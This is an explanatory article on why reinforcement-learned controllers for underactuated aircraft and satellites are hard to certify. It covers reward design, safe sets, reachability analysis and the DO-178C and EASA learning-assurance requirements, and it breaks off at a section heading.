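# Certifying the safety of reinforcement-learned controllers for underactuated vehicles

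## What is a learned controller, and what would it mean to certify one?

A flight controller turns measurements (where the aircraft is, how fast it flies, which way it points) into commands for the engine and the control surfaces. In a conventional design, engineers write the rule that links the two, and they can name the requirement behind each part of it. In a learned controller, a computer finds the rule by trial and error, usually in simulation. This rule, called a policy, is usually a neural network, a layered arithmetic formula with thousands of coefficients, or weights, that are adjusted during training. Certification is an aviation authority's formal finding that an aircraft or system meets the applicable safety rules. A learned controller is hard to certify because its behaviour depends on weights that no engineer chose to meet a particular requirement.

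An uncrewed wingman may have to join a lead aircraft by closing the gap between them and then holding a set position relative to the lead without hitting it. Pilots call this manoeuvre a rejoin. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes preparations to fly it at full scale, with a neural network commanding the wingman, a crewed aircraft in the lead, and a safety pilot on the test aircraft who can take over at any time. It lists providing sufficient evidence of safe operation among the key challenges.

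### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning produces a policy from a score. For a rejoin, the designer scores each moment of the flight instead of specifying how to fly it. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small example with all the usual parts, built at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. At each step, the policy receives a state of four numbers: the course and speed of the formation point (the spot where the wingman should be), and the bearing and distance from the wingman to that point. The policy returns an action, which is a desired course and speed. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward and computes a reward between 0 and 1 that grows as the wingman nears the formation point. A full run of these steps is called an episode. It lasts 360 simulated seconds, or less if the aircraft drift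 too far apart, and the next one starts from new random positions.

Training maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return G varies because the starting positions vary, so training increases its average, J(π) = E[G], where π is the policy. The algorithm runs many episodes, adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely, and repeats.

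As Strand and colleagues point out, the policy can run without the learning algorithm once training stops. It still maps states to actions, but rewards no longer change it. If it also makes no random choices, it is a fixed function that gives the same command for the same input on every flight. This helps certification considerably, because an authority can examine one function that will not change after approval. But the function alone does not determine how the aircraft will behave, because policy and vehicle form a closed loop in which each action changes the state the policy receives next. A slightly odd command can therefore take the aircraft into states that training seldom visited.

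The reward function is not deployed with the controller, although it is the closest thing to a statement of purpose that the designer wrote. It often expresses that purpose loosely. The Norwegian reward is a Gaussian curve so wide that, by its published parameter, a wingman 100 metres from its slot still earns about 0.995 of a possible 1. It contains no term for the distance to the lead aircraft. That is reasonable for the system's intended use, simulating opponents and partners in pilot training, but plainly inadequate for real aircraft. NASA trained a small drone to resolve traffic conflicts by changing heading, using rewards both during and at the end of each episode, a common way to combine several aims in one number.

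### The rejoin task in its simplest form

Much of the research on verifying learned controllers uses a stripped-down rejoin. It goes back to Cunningham, McCarroll and colleagues, in *SafeRL*, a public software library in which the wingman must enter a region fixed relative to the lead's position and orientation, and stay there. In the two-dimensional version each aircraft has a position (x, y), a heading ψ and a speed v, and moves by the equations

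dx/dt = v cos ψ,  dy/dt = v sin ψ,  dψ/dt = ω,  dv/dt = a.

For the wingman, the policy chooses the turn rate ω and the acceleration a. This is a Dubins model, in which the aircraft always travels in the direction its nose points. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) derives the three-dimensional version from the full equations of flight, mainly by assuming that the angle of attack and the sideslip (the vertical and sideways angles between the nose and the oncoming air) are negligible.

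Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, describe the network that flies it. Eight numbers go in: position, heading and speed for each of the two aircraft. They pass through two hidden layers of 256 units. Eight numbers come out, in two groups of four. The largest value in one group selects one of four rudder options, and the largest in the other selects one of four throttle options, so the wingman only ever has sixteen commands to choose from. ("Rudder" is a label for the turn command here. Real aircraft turn mainly by banking.)

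This network is tiny by neural network standards, but it still has 70,152 weights and offsets, and reading them would not tell an engineer whether the wingman crosses ahead of the lead or behind it. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues identify this opacity as what limits such controllers in aerospace, where one mistake can be disastrous.

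### What makes a vehicle underactuated

An underactuated vehicle has fewer independent controls than degrees of freedom, so it cannot accelerate in every direction at will. Control theory makes this exact with a rank condition. Write the equations of motion as

q″ = f(q, q′) + B(q, q′)u,

where q lists the n coordinates that fix the vehicle's position and orientation, u lists the commands, and the matrix B converts commands into accelerations. The rank of B is the number of independent directions in which the commands can push. If it equals n, then some command produces any acceleration one cares to name, actuator limits aside. If rank B < n, the vehicle is underactuated in that state.

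A fixed-wing aircraft has six degrees of freedom, three of position and three of rotation. *Bio-inspired Wake Tracking for Aircraft Formation Flight Based on Reinforcement Learning*, by Ransquin and Chatelain, uses four commands: aileron, elevator, rudder and thrust. The matrix that maps these commands to accelerations therefore has rank at most four, which makes the aircraft underactuated. No control pushes it directly sideways with much force, so a wingman that needs to move ten metres to the left banks, turns, and turns back.

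A quadcopter also has six degrees of freedom and four commands, but unlike the aircraft, it can hover. Its rotors all push along one axis of its body, so together they supply one thrust and three turning moments, and the quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

The satellite case concerns only orientation, which has three degrees of freedom. Three reaction wheels (spinning masses that turn the satellite one way by speeding up in the other direction) give rank three. If one fails, the rank drops to two, and the remaining wheels cannot directly turn the satellite about the lost axis. Many satellites carry a fourth wheel at an angle to the others, so they can lose one without becoming underactuated. A fault can therefore make a vehicle underactuated mid-mission, while it is controlled by a policy whose training assumed no faults.

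The planar rejoin task keeps only part of this difficulty. With heading counted as a coordinate beside x and y, the wingman has three coordinates and two commands, and it cannot slide sideways. But throttle accelerates it along its nose, and turning accelerates it perpendicular to its nose by vω. Whenever v is above zero, the model wingman can therefore accelerate in any direction in the plane immediately, within the limits on a and ω, whereas a real aircraft must first roll into a bank to turn. A policy that rejoins safely in the planar model has passed an easier test than the aircraft would face. Even the planar model contains states from which no available command prevents a collision.

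### Why anyone wants one

Hand-written behaviour is slow to produce. Strand and colleagues describe how developers interview experienced fighter pilots at length to build simulated ones, but trainees still find these opponents predictable. Meanwhile, systems trained by reinforcement learning had beaten strong human players at Go and StarCraft II and done well in simulated dogfights, and the military took an interest. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) describes two US programmes meant to build on an earlier DARPA air-combat project. One deals with several aircraft acting together with incomplete information, and the other uses F-16s as flying test beds.

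Formation flight offers another reason. The wingtips of a leading aircraft leave two long vortices behind them, and the air rises just outboard of these. A follower in the rising air needs less thrust, but the best spot is small and invisible. Ransquin and Chatelain cite a simplified analysis in which the follower loses half the benefit if it strays more than a tenth of a wingspan from that spot. Instruments that could locate the vortices, such as an on-board laser sensor, add cost and weight.

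They trained a network that needs neither a vortex sensor nor a model of the vortices in flight. Its inputs are the follower's sideways and vertical speeds, and the differences between the follower's accelerations and those of an identical aircraft flying in still air under the same commands. Its outputs are target sideways and vertical speeds for a conventional autopilot. The reward is the extra upward acceleration from the wake, plus a term for how fast that extra acceleration is growing. In simulation, a follower that started two and a half wingspans to the side settled near the best position after flying about 150 wingspans. Three followers in a line, each tracking the aircraft ahead, also kept their places behind a weaving leader, although training had involved only one wake. Their errors grew down the line.

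The predicted saving was 60% of thrust. The paper describes this as an overestimate because its model leaves out parasitic drag (drag unrelated to lift). Flight experiments have found drag reductions of up to 20%, which still saves a lot of fuel.

A more telling result for certification came from changing only the strength of the leader's wake. The follower drifted away from the best position when the wake was stronger. Behind a weaker wake, it moved in line with the leader, towards sinking air, which the paper calls particularly dangerous. It also oscillated, because the network kept steering, as trained, for acceleration values that the new wake did not contain. A different type of leader or the natural decay of the vortices would be enough to cause this.

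### A good score is not a safe policy

A small invented example shows how the average return can hide a collision. Suppose that a rejoin episode lasts 360 seconds, that the wingman earns 1 point for each second in formation, and that a collision ends the episode with a score of −1,000. Ignore discounting. Policy A cuts close behind the lead, reaches its slot in 40 seconds and earns 320 points, but hits the lead once in 10,000 episodes. Policy B goes the long way round, takes 60 seconds, earns 300 points and never hits anything. The expected returns are

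J(A) = 0.9999 × 320 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 319.9,  J(B) = 300.

Policy A scores far higher than B, so training selects A. Raising the collision penalty would reverse this only if the penalty exceeded 199,680 points, and that threshold rises as collisions become rarer. A penalty of any size also has no effect if no collision occurs during training, and there is a 61% chance of that over 5,000 episodes with policy A.

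According to Krasowski (2024), existing methods usually treat safety softly, through the reward or through constraints in the optimisation, and so achieve it "in expectation". A safety claim, by contrast, is that the distance between the aircraft stays above a stated minimum for every starting state in a stated set, every disturbance within stated bounds and every later time. Even a million good episodes do not prove such a claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. Some researchers therefore take safety out of the reward altogether. Rastgoftar (2026), for example, uses a separate mechanism to block unsafe actions during both learning and use.

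### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a design meets its stated requirements, from validation, which shows that those requirements are right for the intended use. For example, the wingman must never come closer to the lead than a set number of metres. Verification involves checking whether the closed loop keeps to this limit. Validation covers whether the distance is large enough and whether it should grow when the lead turns without warning.

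A controller can meet its requirement and still be unfit for its intended use. For example, one could fully verify that the wake-tracking follower settles at the best position behind the leader it trained with. The result would be true but of little use to an airline whose followers will meet many kinds of leader. Further proofs about the network would not reveal this problem, because the fault would lie in the requirement.

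A narrow requirement can also be sound and still be far from what people care about. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest between programs that prove properties of networks. The rejoin controller was among the test cases, and the programs had to determine whether a limited amount of sensor noise could change its command in one given state. Proving that it could not is real verification, but the proof covers a single decision and doesn't establish where the aircraft will be ten seconds later.

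Certification is a decision by an authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency or the US Federal Aviation Administration, on whether both kinds of evidence satisfy its rules. The applicant has to supply that evidence, and part of it concerns unintended behaviour. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed three networks to the same contest, each of which estimates how long a mechanical part will last. It mainly wanted to bring the people who build verification tools closer to the aerospace industry by giving them a realistic case. In describing the networks, the company also notes that new products based on machine learning need approval from certification authorities, and calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing the "absence of unintended functionalities". Reviewers can look for such functions in hand-written code by tracing each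 part back to a requirement, but they can't trace the rejoin network's 70,152 numbers in this way.

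## Why does underactuation make safety harder to show?

A wingman can be at a permitted distance from its lead and still be certain to break the limit a few seconds later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its lead. It is slightly more than 30 metres away, but it is flying too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way. A check of the present distance would miss this, so a safety argument has to cover where the aircraft can still go, which depends on its speed, heading and bank angle and on the limits of its controls.

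### Closing on the lead in a straight line

Suppose the wingman is directly behind a lead that flies straight at constant speed. The wingman closes at v = 10 m/s, can slow by at most a = 1 m/s², and must stay at least 50 metres away. Matching the lead's speed takes 10 seconds, and in that time the gap shrinks by

v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 1) = 50 m.

If the wingman brakes fully from a separation of 120 metres, the gap shrinks to 70 metres, which is safe. Full braking from 90 metres would leave a gap of only 40 metres, and the wingman would cross the 50-metre limit after about 5.5 seconds, still closing at 4.5 m/s. The wingman has not broken any limit at 90 metres, but braking can no longer keep it from doing so.

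A wingman closing at 10 m/s has to start braking by the time it is 100 metres away. If it holds its speed from 120 metres, it reaches that point in two seconds, and it travels another 10 metres during each second of delay in the control loop. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it would have to start braking at 250 metres.

The separation needed for safety also depends on what the lead does. If the lead decelerates at 0.5 m/s² while the wingman brakes, the closing speed falls only half as fast, and the gap shrinks by 100 metres instead of 50. A separation of 120 metres is then too small. Any claim that a state is safe therefore needs a stated assumption about what the lead may do.

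Inertia and weak brakes are enough to cause this problem, even in a fully actuated system like the example, which has one coordinate and one control. Underactuation makes the problem worse because some escape maneuvers then take longer to begin.

### The safe set

The distinction between being clear of danger and being able to stay clear has an exact form. Let x be the state, u the command and U the set of commands that the actuators can deliver, with motion x′ = f(x, u). The constraint set C contains every state that respects the limits now. A set S inside C is control invariant if, from every state in S, some command signal within U keeps the state in S for all later time. The safe set S* is the largest control-invariant set inside C:

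S* = { x in C : some admissible u(·) keeps x(t) in C for all t ≥ 0 }.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works this set out for a robot that drives towards a wall. Shifted by the 50-metre limit, the same formula covers the wingman at distance d:

S* = { (d, v) : d ≥ 50 and, if v > 0, d − 50 ≥ v²/(2a) }.

Robotics researchers call the states that lie in C but outside S* inevitable collision states.

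The safe set S* requires only that some control can keep the vehicle safe, so it depends on the vehicle and its limits rather than on a particular policy. Certifying a policy means showing forward invariance, which means that the closed loop never leaves a certain set once it starts inside it. As Hobbs and colleagues stress, the size and shape of that set depend on the controller. A policy that never brakes harder than 0.6 m/s² needs 83 metres to match speed, so it will break the limit from 120 metres even though the aircraft could have avoided this. Even an engineer who knows S* exactly must still show that the policy takes actions that keep the vehicle safe.

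### What turning adds, and what it costs

In a level turn, the aircraft banks by an angle φ and tilts its lift L. The vertical part of the lift carries the weight, L cos φ = mg, and the horizontal part bends the path, L sin φ = mV²/r. Dividing one equation by the other gives the turn radius:

r = V²/(g tan φ).

In *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019) simulated small uncrewed aircraft that fly at 15 to 25 m/s and turn at up to 13 degrees per second. At top speed, a 30-degree bank gives that turn rate and a turning radius of 25²/(9.81 × 0.577), or about 110 metres.

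With these figures, turning can save the wingman at 90 metres. Suppose the lead flies at 15 m/s and the wingman at 25 m/s, so the wingman still closes at 10 m/s. If the wingman immediately banks to 30 degrees and holds its speed, the separation never falls below about 70 metres. Turning therefore enlarges the safe set to include a state that braking alone could not save.

That calculation assumes the aircraft can bank instantly. If it flies straight for two seconds before the turn takes effect, the smallest separation is about 51 metres. With a three-second delay, it is 42 metres, and the wingman breaks the limit. Underactuation directly causes this delay. The planar rejoin model leaves the delay out, so it would classify as safe some states that a real aircraft could not escape.

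Turning also raises the stall speed. In a bank the wing must produce lift equal to 1/cos φ times the weight, and since lift grows with the square of speed, the stall speed rises by a factor of 1/√cos φ, an increase of 7% at 30 degrees and 41% at 60. A wingman that has already slowed down to avoid the lead may therefore be too slow for a hard turn. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which combines stall, excessive speed and a minimum altitude in a single safety condition, is thus as relevant to this problem as collision studies are.

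The wingman's minimum speed can make the straight-line safe set empty. If the lead slows to 14 m/s and the wingman cannot fly below 15 m/s, the wingman closes at 1 m/s or more for as long as it follows. The wingman therefore has to turn away eventually, whatever the starting distance.

A quadcopter can brake to a hover and stay there, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest loiter circles instead. If a known manoeuvre takes the aircraft safely into a circle that stays clear of traffic, the starting state is safe. This is far easier to check than whether the state is in S*, but it identifies only the states from which that manoeuvre works. This limitation affected a simulation by Squires and colleagues. When they based the check on both aircraft flying straight, two aircraft pointed at each other did not count as safe, so they had to start them two degrees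 off head-on. The head-on start did count as safe when they based the check on both aircraft turning.

Some safety proofs also leave out the actuator limits that make safety hard to show. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* derives a filter to keep an aircraft out of danger, but its formal guarantee puts no limit on the size of the commands. The designers tuned the filter to keep commands reasonable in simulation and left treating actuator limits formally to future work.

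### Why the exact set is costly to compute

The standard general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin that will occur if the vehicle does the best it can from there on. In the straight-line example, the margin is d − 50. Starting from 120 metres, the vehicle can keep d from falling below 70 metres, so the value is +20. Starting from 90 metres, d falls to 40 metres even with the best control, so the value is −10. The safe set contains all states with a value of zero or more.

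To find these values, a solver lays a grid over the state space and stores the present margin at each grid point. It then works backwards in time. At each step, it finds the command that gives the largest margin from each point, updates the stored value, and caps it at the present margin. It repeats this until the values converge.

The method can also cover wind, model error or another aircraft by treating them as an opponent. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe two aircraft as players in a game, where one steers away from a conflict and the other steers towards it and can react to the first player's choice at each instant. A guarantee against such an opponent is strong but pessimistic for a rejoin, since the lead is not trying to hit anyone. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) takes the same approach, with bounds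 on the other craft's thrust or on unmodelled drift, and describes the result as inherently conservative.

The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 points for each state variable, each added variable makes the grid 100 times larger. Using relative positions and headings removes some variables.

| Model | State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line closing | 2 | 10⁴ |
| Planar rejoin, two aircraft | 5 | 10¹⁰ |
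| Planar rejoin, three aircraft | 9 | 10¹⁸ |
| Two aircraft in three dimensions, with bank and pitch | 10 | 10²⁰ |

Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables. The planar rejoin is near that limit, and the three-dimensional one is far beyond it. The three-dimensional rejoin has five more variables, four of which are the bank and pitch angles of the two aircraft. These angles are needed because an aircraft must direct its lift before it can use it to accelerate in a given direction. Underactuation therefore makes the safe set harder to compute and also changes its shape.

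Some methods avoid the full grid, but each has limits. When the equations split into loosely connected parts, engineers can solve the parts separately, and Bansal and colleagues report exact results of this kind for a ten-variable quadcopter model. Derajić trained neural networks to approximate the safe set for systems with up to 13 variables. But a small error near the boundary can label an unsafe state as safe, and good accuracy at sampled states doesn't prove accuracy at the states between them. An engineer who checks a learned policy against a learned safe set therefore has to justify both networks.

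Three aircraft may be unable to avoid a collision even when each pair could do so alone. Squires and colleagues construct a case in which one aircraft can avoid a second only by turning right and a third only by turning left. More formally, the intersection of two control-invariant sets need not be control invariant. Evidence that a wingman and its lead are safe as a pair therefore does not carry over when a second wingman joins. Squires and colleagues address this by requiring each aircraft to have one evasive manoeuvre that works for all its conflicts at once. They simulated 20 aircraft, which form 190 pairs that must all be kept safe. Others give the aircraft a strict order of priority, and each treats those above it as moving obstacles.

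### A satellite with a failed wheel

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (El Hariry, Cini and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairly thorough test of learned control on an underactuated satellite. The team trained policies for ArgoMoon, a small satellite with three reaction wheels. One policy handles the healthy satellite, and nine more cover wheel failures, one for each combination of a failed wheel and a satellite axis to point at a target. Control theory offers little help when a wheel fails. The paper describes complete attitude control with two wheels as an open problem, with existing methods that work only under specific assumptions.

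Each policy is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that issues a command every half second. During training, the team added random delays of 0.5 to 1 second to the control loop so the policies would tolerate the timing of real hardware. For each of the ten tasks, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and kept the one with the highest reward. They ran each of the nine failure controllers 10,000 times in simulation, from starting angles of 144 to 180 degrees, and plotted the worst and average error at every moment.

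The results divide sharply. When the axis to be pointed was the one with the failed wheel, the controllers met a threshold of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. In the other six cases the threshold was 0.05 radians, and convergence took much longer. The geometry explains why. Spinning a satellite about an axis does not change where that axis points, so in the three easy cases the task never needs the missing wheel. In the other six it does, and the satellite has to build the missing rotation out of turns about its two remaining axes. (The paper lists convergence times of 987 to 1,511 seconds for these six, although the runs lasted only 800 seconds. The figures may be counts of half-second steps.)

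The team also ran the policies on the satellite's on-board computer, connected to a processor that simulated the satellite's motion in real time. In tens of these hardware-in-the-loop tests, only a handful for each of the ten policies, the policies brought the satellite towards its target regions, which the paper attributes to the delays injected in training. The paper appeared in 2025 but describes a launch due in 2022 as still to come, and it reports no results from orbit.

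El Hariry and colleagues state that this kind of learning does not guarantee global stability, the property that the satellite reaches and holds its target from every starting state. They used statistics because they consider global stability extremely difficult to prove for a neural network. All 10,000 of their runs began with the wheels at rest and no angular momentum, but a wheel in service may well fail while it is spinning.

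## What do aviation authorities require of a learned controller?

An aviation authority starts from what could happen if a system went wrong. The developer lists the ways in which the system can fail, ranks each by its worst plausible effect, and shows that the more severe failures are correspondingly rare. For large aeroplanes, the usual targets are:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software assurance level |
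|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | D |

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. Lighter aircraft can have looser targets. For the simplest single-engined aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted one catastrophic failure per million flight hours.

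A collision between a wingman and a crewed lead is catastrophic on any of these scales. Policy A in the earlier invented example collides once in 10,000 rejoins. At one rejoin per hour, its collision rate would be 100,000 times the large-aeroplane target. A combat wingman would need approval from a military authority, which has its own airworthiness criteria, but an airliner that follows another to save fuel would fall under the civil rules.

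These probabilities suit parts that break at random, because engineers can estimate from experience how often a pump seizes. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it gives the same wrong output whenever the same conditions recur, as does a mistake in a learned policy that no longer changes. There is no accepted way to estimate the rate of undiscovered mistakes, so authorities assign software an assurance level instead of a failure rate. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce that the software meets its requirements.

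### From requirement to code to test

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. Developers who follow it document the links between each requirement, the code that implements it, and the tests that check it.

Suppose an engineer writes the braking logic by hand for the straight-line case, in which the wingman must stay 50 metres from its lead and can slow at 1 m/s². The high-level requirement is the 50-metre limit. From this the engineer derives a low-level requirement, which is detailed enough to code without more information: brake fully whenever d − 50 ≤ v²/2. The engineer can implement this in a line or two of code and also use it to choose tests. At 120 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, d − 50 is 70 and v²/2 is 50, so the aircraft should not brake yet. At 90 metres and the same speed, d − 50 is 40, so the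 aircraft should brake.

A reviewer can follow this chain down to check that every requirement is implemented in code, and up to look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the requirements-based tests execute. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. If the tests never execute some of the code, either a test is missing or that code is unnecessary.

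### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list where machine learning departs from this practice in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they have a stake in a workable route to approval, but their technical points are easy to check against the rejoin network.

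The 50-metre limit can serve as a high-level requirement for a learned policy just as it can for a hand-written one. But training turns a reward into 70,152 numbers without producing a low-level requirement like the braking rule. A developer could declare those numbers to be the low-level requirements and test that the code multiplies and adds them correctly. Those tests would not show whether the numbers keep the wingman 50 metres from its lead, so the gap would now lie between the high-level and low-level requirements.

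For less critical functions, a developer may still be able to comply with the existing standards. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) cites work by Dmitriev and colleagues showing that a low-criticality system can comply under certain assumptions about its development. Those assumptions apply only to supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers.

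Structural coverage stops being informative, because a policy that always flew into the lead would get the same score as a safe one. The 512 hidden units of the rejoin network can share a few lines of code, which multiply inputs by weights, add up the results and, in the most common design, replace a negative total with zero. A single flight state will normally give some units positive totals and others negative ones, so it executes every statement in those lines and both outcomes of their one real decision. The stricter rule for level A adds nothing, because that decision contains only one condition. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

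This removes the usual way of finding unintended behaviour. In hand-written code, an unwanted response often comes from separate lines that a reviewer can find and delete. In a network, the weights that produce a bad response to a lead vehicle slowing down in a turn also produce good responses elsewhere. An engineer has to find the flight states that trigger the bad response, and cannot remove it without changing other behaviour.

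Moving the network onto the aircraft can also introduce errors. Developers train the network on workstations and then convert it to run on a small avionics computer, which may round numbers differently. When the rejoin network's two highest-scoring turn commands are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores highest.

The wider aircraft rules also have gaps. An authority can fill them with special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules did not anticipate. One from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, finds the specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning systems.

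### Learning assurance

EASA's main response is learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the process that produced the model. EASA set it out in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in 2024 to show applicants what it was likely to expect. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It must also show that the trained component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises to inputs absent from training, and is robust to disturbances and unusual conditions.

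Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and up again through the tests. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For a learned component, the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Write the component's requirements and define its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work.
2. Collect and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
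3. Train the model.
4. Verify the trained model, including how well it generalises and how robust it is.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
6. Verify the converted model against its requirements, first as a component and then as part of the aircraft.

EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on how to approve machine learning, includes a diagram that separates work on the learned component from work on the whole system. Conventional safety assessment still applies to the system around the learned component, and steps 5 and 6 of the diagram still use the existing software and hardware standards.

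Reinforcement learning fits step 2 badly. A supervised runway detector learns from photographs on which somebody has marked the runway, and an auditor can inspect both. A rejoin policy generates its own data by flying in a simulator, so a policy that turns earlier will visit different states. Nobody has marked the correct command in each state. To check the data, an auditor would have to check the simulator, the starting positions and the reward.

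Step 4 also becomes harder. EASA asks for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model may perform in service than in testing. One of the simplest bounds, due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, covers a model tested on n independent cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, its measured error rate differs from the true one by no more than

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

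For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is about 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. Successive states within a flight are not independent, because each command affects the next state. Treating each episode as one case solves that problem, but the starting positions and the lead's behaviour must still have the same distribution as in service.

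According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA also wants evidence of stable behaviour across the entire operational design domain, including its edges and corners. The paper describes statistical testing alone as insufficient because no finite set of tests covers a large space of inputs.

The domain itself is hard to specify. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper with authors from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers have had no further guidance on how to define it, and offers a tabular language for doing so. For a rejoin, a table of separate ranges would be misleading. It might allow distances of 50 to 500 metres and closing speeds of 0 to 20 m/s, which sound reasonable separately but together include a wingman 60 metres behind its lead and closing at 20 m/s. This wingman needs 200 metres to match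 speed by braking and has only 10 before it breaks the 50-metre limit. A policy can also start inside its domain and fly the aircraft out of it.

### Who is in control, and what they need to know

EASA also classifies systems by the role left to people, and EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, describes four levels. A Level 0 system processes information without dealing directly with a user, and a Level 1 system helps a person perceive, analyse or decide. A Level 2 system makes decisions and acts on them under human oversight, while a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The planned rejoin flight looks like Level 2 because a safety pilot can take over. An uncrewed wingman that nobody supervises continuously would be Level 3.

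This scale is separate from the assurance levels A to D. A fully automatic system that sorts maintenance photographs may do little harm, while an assistant that gives bad advice during a landing can be dangerous.

The 2024 Concept Paper covers only Levels 1 and 2. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will at first accept no learned components at assurance levels A or B, and will consider only those trained offline by supervised learning. An uncrewed wingman flown by reinforcement learning is outside this initial scope because of its training method, its autonomy and the consequences of a collision. EASA does not lower the required assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

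EASA's explainability objectives distinguish between two audiences. One consists of engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need development explainability, meaning enough technical detail to justify the model's behaviour and find the cause of a fault. If a wingman suddenly turned towards its lead aircraft, they would want to know which inputs led to that command, whether nearby states produce it too, and which version of the policy was running. EASA therefore links explainability to recording data in service.

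The people who use the system need operational explainability. EASA's definition requires information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing. For an uncrewed wingman, the users would be the crew of the lead aircraft and any remote supervisor. A pilot who sees the wingman turning needs to know within seconds whether it is crossing behind as planned or has lost track of the formation, and a ranking of the network's inputs would be useless for this.

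A network's internal logic may be impossible to explain fully, in which case EASA expects extra safety measures for the remaining risk. Developers can also use explanation methods, such as extracting rules from the network, but those rules also need checking.

### The rules as they stand in 2026

The Concept Paper is not law, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing special conditions with an individual applicant. EASA is also turning the material into regulations through a separate rulemaking task. The terms of reference for that task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use the 2024 issue of the paper as their basis, so the rulemaking began from a text that did not cover reinforcement learning.

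EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for a later extension. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general standards to individual fields of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but when AVweb reported on EASA's AI conference that September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

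EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance on 3 June 2026, in Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. The new issue also adds Level 3 automation and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments until 12 August. It still called the issue "proposed" in its paper for the September conference of regulators, so applicants had a draft to work from but no final objectives for a policy like the wingman's.

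mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, summarises the draft's opening chapters. By its account, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty that remains. The operational design domain acts as a "proxy" for traceability. In place of a link from each output to a written rule, the developer shows that the output occurred within conditions that the system can handle.

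The draft divides Level 3 into Level 3A, where a person can step in when the system raises an alert, and Level 3B, where no person takes part. When a wingman is closing at 10 m/s and only a few seconds remain, an alert may come too late for a remote supervisor to help. EASA also allows for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors in place of a human. This resembles run-time assurance, for which ASTM already has a standard.

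According to the same summary, EASA may lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. Usual practice considers only the harm that a failure could do. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it would be unlikely to help a wingman that could collide with a crewed lead.

### A joint standard and the FAA's case-by-case route

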